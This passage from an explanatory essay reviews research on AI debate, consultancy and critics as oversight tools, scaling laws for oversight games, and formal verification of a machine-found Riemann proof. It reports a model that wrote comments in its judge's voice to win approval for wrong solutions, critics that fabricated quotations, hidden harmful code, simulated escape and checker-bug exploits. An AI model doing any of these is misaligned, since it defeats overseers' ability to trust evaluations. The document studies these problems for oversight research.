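| Use a weaker AI model as the judge | Some mixture of facts, reasoning ability and perhaps concepts | A model may have different weaknesses from a person |
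| Give non-experts a specialist question | Facts, and sometimes concepts | An expert already knows the answer |

A weaker model is the most convenient judge, but experiments that use one are the hardest to interpret. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that such a judge may reason about the arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. The gap between two models may also differ from the gap between people and a superhuman AI.

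These methods imitate length only slightly. Carro and colleagues gave each of their two debaters three turns and asked them to use no more than 100 words a turn, so a judge had about 600 words to read.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In an early set of experiments, published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. The judges did not have full access to the passage, and one or two turns of argument did not significantly improve their accuracy.

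In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer exchanges and recruited better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, and the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so nobody could pass off invented ones. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. When consultants defended the wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

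The researchers also scored how well the judges' confidence matched the truth. A judge earned

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who said "50 per cent" and stopped at once would score −1. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer would score about −6.6, before any penalty for extra rounds. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The average judge in a consultancy would therefore have scored better by admitting ignorance at the start and not listening. Part of that loss came from the penalty for long sessions and part from misplaced confidence.

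Debate reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. When debate judges were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. An energy board that approved plans at that level of confidence would be wrong in about one decision in eight.

Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of the judges' mistakes and found that some mistakes had more than one. In 52 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Judges also overlooked a clear argument in 38 per cent of the mistaken debates and stopped after a single round in 25 per cent. The ministry could prevent some of these errors by training the board and requiring another round before any vote.

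Judges seem to become more accurate when debaters are more skilful, but less accurate when consultants are. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were right about as often in debates (78 per cent) as in consultancies (80 per cent). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than the right one (74 per cent). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and so became less accurate. By contrast, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges of debates about hidden texts became more accurate when the AI debaters were more persuasive.

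These are good results for debate, but the judges mainly lacked facts that a quotation could supply. Any of them could have answered the question after reading the story for an hour. If the energy board's only problem were that it had not seen the battery manuals, a debater could solve it by quoting them.

### When nothing is hidden

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. On tasks with no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the experiments with hidden stories.

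An AI critic is a simpler aid than a full debate. William Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries. In 2024 OpenAI researchers found that a model called CriticGPT does the same for code. These critics sometimes report problems that do not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticise, so people may need better critics just to find flaws as well as they did before.

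Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when a critic helps a weaker judge that can already see everything. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. Another copy of the same model, acting as the critic, then agreed or disagreed based on its own assessment. A weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the AI also defended its own solution, so it did not have to lie.

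The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of cases it judged correctly.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99 per cent | 98 per cent |
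| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | None detected | 82 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | None detected | 67 per cent | 53 per cent |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. The share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected barely rose. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at this. The judge also did less checking when it had a critic's input, and only summarised each side's arguments.

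A human board could easily do the same. After hearing an AI attack the grid plan, its members might feel that someone had already checked the plan and examine less of it themselves. This is more dangerous because the critics seldom invented faults and mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, so a critic's failure to find a fault is only weak evidence that the plan is sound.

Judges who read only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. For a single decision, one independent critique may be nearly as useful as a debate and require far fewer resources, at least where the judge can check the objection.

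### People who already believe something

Overseers usually have views on a question before they hear an AI's arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Each participant gave an opinion before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

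The figures for false approval are more worrying. The consultant defended a wrong answer in 230 sessions, and the judge ended up agreeing with it in 144 of them (63 per cent), despite being free to ask any question. In 73 of those 144 sessions, the judge had held the same wrong opinion beforehand. In the other 71, the judge had started with the right answer and gave it up.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and worse than that after consultancies, scoring 0.335. In both formats, they were most overconfident when they felt more than 80 per cent sure.

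Judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20.0 points more confident on average. Those who stayed wrong after a debate became 9.9 points more confident, so debate roughly halved the growth in misplaced confidence but did not reverse it.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They chose subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown models of embryos. In one debate, an AI had to argue that the United States had never restricted a market for supersonic passenger flights, since nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent cited Concorde as a counterexample.

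| Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3 per cent | 57.6 per cent | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3 per cent | 48.8 per cent | 57.4 | 73.4 |

Of these experiments, the consultancy one is the closest to an energy board questioning an AI about its plan. People questioned one capable AI for three rounds and became 16 points more confident without being right more often. That rise is hard to justify however confidence is measured. The scale used here ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a 73 on it is not quite a 73 per cent probability.

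Debate helped, but the judges still did only a little better than chance. 38 of the 92 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Among those who began with a false belief about the general subject, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so more than half were still wrong after hearing a strong AI argue for the truth.

After a debate, judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read debates before a group discussion, and 61 per cent of them were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or above, 75 per cent were right. A board that acted only on verdicts this confident would set aside nearly three quarters of its decisions and still get a quarter of the rest wrong.

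### Votes and discussions

The energy ministry has a board, so it matters how several judges combine their opinions. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65.3 per cent.

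In another part of the study, small groups read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before and 62.2 per cent after. Their average confidence rose from 56.3 to 71.1 over the whole procedure. This suggests that a board should record its members' votes before they confer, though ten minutes is very short for a discussion of a national plan.

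Panels of AI judges also handled disagreement worse when all the members were copies of one model. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. When the seven judges were a mixture of models with different assigned personalities, they abandoned right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time. A ministry that wanted AI advisers to judge a debate would do better to use a mixture of models.

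### Widening the gap

A judge who can supervise a slightly stronger AI may fail with a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to detect or stop the deception of a "Houdini". They rated the players by the Elo system used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)),

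with *E*_H and *E*_G as the two players' ratings in that game. A player 400 points behind an opponent should win about one game in 11. The researchers also gave each model a general rating, from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and measured how skill at each game changed with it.

In the debate game, the judge was the Guard. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that improving the judge helps even against persuasive opponents. In another game, the Houdini hid a harmful function in a program and the Guard inspected the code. Greater capability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid the harmful function better. The programs were short, and a person could often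 spot their flaws easily, unlike a flaw that depends on two steps hundreds of pages apart.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if developers used a chain of AIs to cross a large gap. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every link must hold, so three links that each work 80 per cent of the time succeed together only 51 per cent of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, with the best number of links, the estimated chances of success were:

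- 51.7 per cent for debate
- 13.5 per cent for Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor
- 10.0 per cent for the hidden harmful function
- 9.4 per cent for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developers

Debate appears to work far better than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would win half the time, while a random player would almost never win the others. The debate figure is therefore close to what no supervision would achieve. These figures are extrapolated from simple games in which researchers told the models to deceive, so they are poor forecasts for any real system. They also count only wins and losses and do not show whether a losing Guard knew it was outmatched.

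### Training against a weaker judge

In the experiments described so far, the debaters did not learn from the judge's decisions. Training on those decisions gives an AI thousands of chances to find out what a judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers could use them to check its decisions.

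When the model simply presented its solutions, it soon learned to win approval for incorrect ones by writing comments in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already approved the work. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse, much as in Wen and colleagues' experiments with human evaluators.

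Adding a critic that earned points by persuading the judge to reject the solution largely prevented this. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept the accuracy it had gained. At its peak, the model solved 74.7 per cent of new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. Keeping that accuracy matters more than the slightly higher peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

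This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless designers restrain them. But a subtle flaw, perhaps including the one in the grid plan, may take more than 150 words to explain. In similar experiments by L. Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic also learned to win with false objections.

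Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again. A board that understands little should therefore insist on hearing the solver's reply to the critic, even though rebuttals added almost nothing for Elasky and colleagues' more capable judges.

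In one small experiment within this study, the researchers trained a critic to say whether solutions were right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. They then rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Persuading the judge was much harder for the critic than finding the correct verdict. Similarly, Bob may know that the relays will open and still fail to convince the energy board.

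Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judge lacked. Debate did well when the judge lacked a fact that a debater could supply, such as a line in a story. It did less well when the judge could already see the problem and the proposed answer, because the judge then needed the ability to check an argument, which hearing an argument does not provide.

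The effect of debate also depends on how capable the judge is to begin with. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a far smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, apparently because it could not evaluate arguments from a stronger model. Debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow their arguments. The results with human judges fit this explanation only if people fall within that range, and the researchers call their interpretation tentative.

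Researchers also compare debate with different alternatives. A consultant who must lie half the time makes almost any other method look good. An AI that usually tells the truth would mislead people less often, but people would also have less reason to doubt it. A fairer comparison is with an AI that defends whatever it believes, and debate helped in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings when compared this way.

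### Flaws that nobody can find and plans that nobody can mark

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) identifies the obfuscated argument as the main known way debate can fail. None of the experiments above was designed to test it. Carro and colleagues used questions that need knowledge but little step-by-step reasoning, and Elasky and colleagues state that the theory of obfuscated arguments does not fit their format. The best evidence from people is still OpenAI's 2019 physics debates, which revealed the problem but did not measure how often such arguments mislead judges.

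Researchers could plant one flaw in a long argument, chosen so that neither debater can locate it, and measure how often judges accept the argument and how sure they are. For example, the argument could be about a large number whose factors only the researchers know.

Debate is harder to test on a plan that no available person can understand, because researchers need some way to check the judge's verdict. In the studies with human judges, a person could have found the right answer by reading the story, the medical research or an encyclopaedia. A computer can check some answers that people cannot follow, by running a program or comparing a solution with a stored result. But no computer can try the grid plan on the real country before the board votes. Researchers could use a simulated country, but its makers would have to include the batteries, the relays and the way they interact, and the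 simulation would miss any effects that nobody had thought to include.

The judges in these experiments also had to choose between two contradictory answers, so they knew that one was wrong. Overseers in real life don't get that warning. The energy board sees a single plan from an AI whose earlier plans all worked, so its members may be less suspicious than the judges, who were already too confident.

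Michael and colleagues consider debates in which the best arguments on both sides are too complex for the judge. They hope that such a debate would end in a stalemate with the judge still unsure, so the board would know there was a gap in its understanding. They acknowledge that this depends on judges knowing when to be unsure, and their own judges were least reliable at this when they felt most certain.

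## Acting on a plan that nobody understands, or refusing it

Suppose the energy board realises in time that it does not understand the grid plan. The debate ended in an argument about averaging periods, two specialists listed assumptions that nobody could guarantee, and most members admit that they would be guessing. They have a recognised gap, and they can respond to it in four ways:

- check the plan against some standard without understanding how it works;
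- try it in small steps that they can reverse;
- send it back, and accept only a plan they can follow;
- refuse it and keep the grid they have.

The first would be the most valuable if it worked, because the board would get the whole plan without a long delay. It depends on *verification*, checking that a proposed answer or plan meets a standard. People can sometimes verify an answer without understanding how anyone found it, as with the Rubik's Cube. AI researchers have argued for years about how far this extends.

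### Is a plan easier to check than to make?

Yudkowsky argues that people could not check any plan powerful enough to be decisive. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He based his objection on research and development, where he considers verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to have one, and testing a quantum computer takes far less work than building one. Christiano limited the claim about software to cases where the checker can run the program and the programmer supplies clear explanations and good tests.

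John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that in many fields most of the difficulty is knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to. Someone who lacks that knowledge can't check the work either. A customer who cannot program can see that a website loads, but would not think to ask how hard it will be to change the code next year. Wentworth also argues that a precise specification of what a program should do is usually about as hard to write as the program.

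Wentworth thinks people miss flaws even in things they buy and use every day. His best-known example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, and warm outside air leaks into the house to replace it, which wastes some of the cooling. A second hose would largely solve this. Single-hose machines still sell well and get good reviews, because their owners feel the cold air in front of them and don't think about the warm air coming in under the door. Christiano thought Wentworth exaggerated the loss. Some buyers may reasonably prefer a cheaper machine, but few seem to know they are making that choice.

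Experts miss flaws too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found a mistake. Kempe's mistake was accidental, but an AI trying to get its plan approved could look for the mistakes that its checkers tend to miss. Christiano answers that building a computer chip that only looks useful is harder than building a useful one, and that a critic could expose the fake more easily than its maker could design it. His answer depends on a capable and honest critic, as debate does.

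Even if Christiano is right about all his examples, the board could still be unable to check the plan. He compares the difficulty of checking a plan with the difficulty of producing it, but the board needs checking to be easy enough for the board itself to do. If a plan would take people a thousand years of work to produce and a hundredth of that to check, checking it would still take ten years.

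Yudkowsky and Christiano are also partly arguing about different plans. Yudkowsky is talking about pivotal acts, which are too large to test first. Christiano draws his evidence from ordinary research and doesn't think any single act has to be pivotal. He expects AI to reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better safety research and convincing demonstrations of risk. If he is right, overseers may never need to approve the kind of plan Yudkowsky considers impossible to check.

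### Where each side is right

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people can evaluate its results. The grid plan contains questions of all three kinds:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Question in the grid plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" research | They measure it on a clear scale | Does the new software forecast demand more accurately? |
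| Normal science | They use experiments, replication and review by specialists | How quickly do batteries respond to a new price? |
| Conceptual research | They mostly have to think and argue | Has the plan left out anything that people would hate to lose? |

Christiano's claim is very plausible for the forecasts and fairly plausible for the batteries, where it depends largely on his conditions about tests and explanations. It is weakest for the last question. He believes people can evaluate philosophy and predictions about the future more easily than they can produce them, but grants that the evidence there is less objective. Yudkowsky and Wentworth have the stronger argument on questions like this, because a board that doesn't know what is missing has nothing to measure.

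The air conditioner example shows that having a clear measure isn't enough. Anyone with a few thermometers could compare the two designs, but buyers judge by the air in front of the machine. Likewise, the board might measure the price of power every day but never measure how fast the frequency changes.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A recent proof in mathematics is an extreme case of verification without understanding. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The quasi-Riemann proof, which came out six weeks earlier, was 199 pages that number theorists could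 read.

There was no readable account of the proof. Alpöge's English version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), and would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge found that its first theorem began by explaining that a number not equal to one half must be either larger or smaller. He thought it inappropriate to publish anything so unreadable. He also admits that he has not mastered much of the mathematics the proof uses.

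Within a day, other people had established that the proof is correct. The number theorist and Lean expert Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four:

1. *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?* The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
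2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. *Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?* Two independent programs compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. *Is every step valid?* Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

A checker of this kind confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by one of a small set of rules, which requires no understanding of what a prime number is. A computer can do this quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker needed less than 28 minutes, whereas twelve referees gave up checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture after four years.

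Checking a formal proof also works if its author is dishonest. According to Quanta Magazine, formal proof aims to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". An AI trained to please human judges can learn to write convincing nonsense, but persuasive writing doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof.

A dishonest AI could instead look for a bug in the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that some people who work on Lean began to worry about this in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding such bugs. He had not seen an AI exploit one without being told to, but people did find several in a short time, in Lean and in other systems. He then created a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof,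 so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026) both used Claude, an author of the proof, to run their checks. But Claude only operated the checking programs, and other people ran the same programs on the same files. This is very different from eight engineers all repeating one AI's opinion.

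### What mathematicians still lack

The checkers show that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) responded to the news with "Amazing!" and added that he keeps telling students that understanding is the goal. He looks forward to learning about the proof as mathematicians come to understand it together. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the proof's ideas to take years.

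The Association for Human Mathematics was much more hostile in *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that AI companies were asking scientists to entrust their work to machines those companies control. Its complaint about responsibility applies equally to an energy board. The association also wrote that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, but the checks have left far less doubt about it than there is about most proofs that people have read.

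People are starting to understand the proof. Rubinstein reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed every check the next day. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide is unfinished and derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen statements that it does not prove.

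A human-written manuscript appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof, but it is an unfinished draft with known problems, so it does not count as a second proof. Ravi Vakil (2026), a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which uses no AI, in *Hurried Announcement*. Vakil wrote that his colleague Brian Conrad had studied it for months and that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had told him of problems they found with the help of AI models. According to the news agency IANS (2026), he said mathematicians would have to resolve these before they could accept the proof. The blog Number 10, in *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge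 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that Masullo considers it far from ready.

So for a few days, mathematicians had an argument that was certainly right but that nobody could read, along with a flawed one that experts could read. A board may likewise be able to follow a plan that has problems. Readers have also caught errors in AI mathematics written in ordinary language. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of errors.

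The missing explanation does no harm for some purposes. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now remove that condition from all of them. An energy board would be in an excellent position to act on the grid plan if someone could give it a similar certificate.

### Why a plan is not a theorem

Someone still has to read the statement of the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state what Alpöge proved and shows what would go wrong without each condition. For example, the part about Dirichlet L-functions covers only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Including zeros with real part 0 would have made the statement false, because some of these functions have a column of zeros there.

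That mistake would have been harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. If the lines had excluded too many zeros, Claude could have proved them correctly, every checker would have accepted the proof, and people would have believed it proved more than it did. Only someone who knows what the hypothesis is supposed to mean can notice such a mistake, and plenty of people can when the problem is famous and the statement is twenty lines long.

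The board could ask for a theorem about the grid. It might be:

for every pattern of battery responses that the rules allow, |d*f*/d*t*| ≤ 1 hertz per second at all times,

where *f* is the frequency of the grid. An AI that tried to prove this about the original plan would fail, and its failure would lead the board to the flaw. If the AI repaired the pricing rule and then proved the theorem, the board could be sure that this particular blackout would not happen in the mathematical model of the grid.

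A proof that a plan won't open the grid's relays applies to a model of the grid, so whether they could open on the real grid depends on how well the model describes the country. If the model left out the country's million electric cars, the proof would still be valid, but the relays would open anyway. Proofs about the zeta function don't have this problem, because the function is exactly what its definition makes it.

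The board would also have to think of a theorem for every kind of harm it wanted to exclude, which is as hard as thinking of the right questions to ask the AI. Nobody knows how to write a general statement that would cover every harm. A printed timetable of nightly power cuts, for example, would satisfy "No household loses power without warning." "This plan is good for us" has no formal version, because people disagree about what it means, and many of them would discover what they care about only after losing it.

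Formal proof can also create a gap that nobody notices if people misunderstand what the computer has checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a result about fluids that OpenAI announced with both a written proof and a Lean proof. They found that the two proofs did not correspond, so the successful check was no evidence that the written one was correct. A board could easily read an explanation of a plan in English, hear that a computer had verified the plan, and assume that the computer had verified the explanation.

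Proofs can still do a lot within these limits. An AI could prove that the control software never sends two contradictory commands, or that no more than 500 megawatts of batteries can respond to one price under the rules. The board could then spend its time on the model and on what it wants from the plan. But AI may improve much faster at what can be proved than at the rest. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the Riemann proof will extend to "anything you can definitely test". If so, boards would see plans that pass every available test but are no more reliable on the questions nobody can test.

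### Trying the plan in small steps

The board might try the plan in one town first, since the real grid can reveal things that no model includes. People would only need to recognise a bad result and be able to stop, not understand the plan. Christiano points out that people usually solve technical problems by trying something and fixing what fails. He agrees with Yudkowsky that with a sufficiently dangerous AI there is a first "critical" try that has to succeed, but he thinks people can learn a great deal from failures before then.

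How much the board learns depends on whether the harm appears at a small scale. Suppose the full plan covers 12,000 batteries of 100 kilowatts each, which together change their output by 1,200 megawatts and make the frequency change at 1.2 hertz per second. The relays open at 1. If the effect is proportional to the number of batteries, the trial would go like this:

| Stage | Batteries | Change in output | Change in frequency | Relays |
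|---|---|---|---|---|
| One town | 200 | 20 megawatts | 0.02 hertz per second | Stay closed |
| One region | 3,000 | 300 megawatts | 0.3 hertz per second | Stay closed |
| Whole country | 12,000 | 1,200 megawatts | 1.2 hertz per second | Open |

The trial helps much more if an engineer decides beforehand what to measure. If the board only asked whether the lights stayed on, it would see two complete successes and then a national blackout. If it recorded the grid's frequency, it would see the frequency change fifteen times as fast in the second stage as in the first, and could work out what would happen in the third. The trial would also have to include nights of low demand, when fewer power stations are running to steady the grid.

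A trial of any size can miss rare harms. If the plan would cause a disaster once in ten years on average, a one-year trial has about a 90 per cent chance of ending without one. Trials can also miss harms that develop slowly. No trial of a refrigerator in the 1930s would have revealed the damage to the ozone layer.

Some steps are also hard to undo. The ministry could restore the old pricing rule in an afternoon, but it could not quickly replace a power station it had demolished because the new system no longer needed it. Even if each step could be reversed when the board approves it, the whole plan might not be reversible once the old control rooms have closed and the people who ran them have retired. The board could pay to keep the old system ready for several years, but this would use up part of the savings.

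A trial is weaker still against an AI that wants to mislead its overseers, which could propose a plan that works well until the last stage. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, in AI systems that can't yet do great harm. He also admits that ordinary success may mislead people, because companies will probably be able to build valuable products without making AI safe. Nothing will then force them to solve the problem before it is too late.

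### Accepting only what people can follow

The board could return the plan and ask for one that its members understand. OpenAI's mathematics experiments suggest that an AI can learn to produce work people understand, but loses some ability in doing so. The loss could be much larger for a grid than for school mathematics if the best plans are good because they coordinate thousands of devices in ways nobody can follow.

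The Riemann proof is encouraging, because the loss of human understanding is turning out to be partly temporary. Five days of further work by people and AI made the proof more than two hundred times shorter. The energy board could similarly ask the AI to spend a few more weeks looking for a simpler plan with nearly the same savings. But the shortened proof still has 76,000 lines. A mathematician who spent one minute on each would need about seven months of full-time work, and might finish knowing that every line was right without knowing why the proof works.

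An AI could also easily satisfy the board by simplifying the explanation, as with the hourly model of the grid, without simplifying the plan. Enforcing a rule that people must be able to follow the plan would therefore take something like a comprehension audit, and the examiner would have to ask about the real grid rather than the simplified model.

### The price of waiting and refusing

If the board refuses the plan, the country keeps a grid that no single person understands either. The current grid has worked for decades, which is evidence in its favour, but power stays expensive and the old blackouts continue. The board has to compare the dangers of the new plan with these problems, not with perfect safety.

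Waiting is often better than refusing outright, and a simple calculation shows when. Let *F* be the chance that the plan has a disastrous flaw, *D* the chance that another year of study would find it, *H* the harm it would do and *C* the cost of a year's delay. Another year is worth its price if

*F* · *D* · *H* > *C*.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the plan has a flaw, and that the flaw would cause $20 billion of harm. A year of study would have a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and the delay would cost $2 billion. The study would prevent $3 billion of expected harm, so the board should wait. If nobody finds a flaw in that year, the chance that there is one falls to about 18 per cent. A second year of study would then prevent only about $1.8 billion of expected harm, which is less than another $2 billion delay would cost, so the board should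 stop studying and decide.

Whether the board should wait depends on *D*. If the specialists could never understand the plan, *D* is zero and the board gains nothing by waiting. If an AI can help them find flaws that they can then confirm for themselves, *D* may be high enough to justify a short delay. The calculation also works only for harm that people can put a figure on and recover from. If the plan might kill everyone, no savings on electricity could make up for even a small remaining chance of a flaw.

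Competition can make even a sensible delay hard to maintain. Suppose one manufacturer accepts only plans its managers can follow, while a rival accepts whatever its AI recommends. If this cuts the rival's costs by 5 per cent a year, they will be 40 per cent lower after ten years. The careful company may be out of business before one of the rival's plans goes badly wrong. A law that bound both companies would remove this pressure within one country, but not between countries. Christiano calls a ban on building powerful AI a difficult policy problem, because it needs the kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the danger was clear and countries had much less to gain by cheating. A ban on plans that people can't follow would be even harder to enforce, since an inspector would have to find out whether a board had understood a plan when it voted for it.

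The Riemann hypothesis was a small example of this pressure. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to improve his manuscript and have enough people read it before any announcement. Then Alpöge released his proof, and Vakil posted the draft within hours. Persiflage thought this was a bad idea because it implied an endorsement from the president of the American Mathematical Society. Number 10 reports that Conrad saw two unpalatable options, which were to publish an unfinished paper or watch an AI company take the credit. The draft went out without the planned year of checking, even though only recognition was at stake and not anyone's safety.
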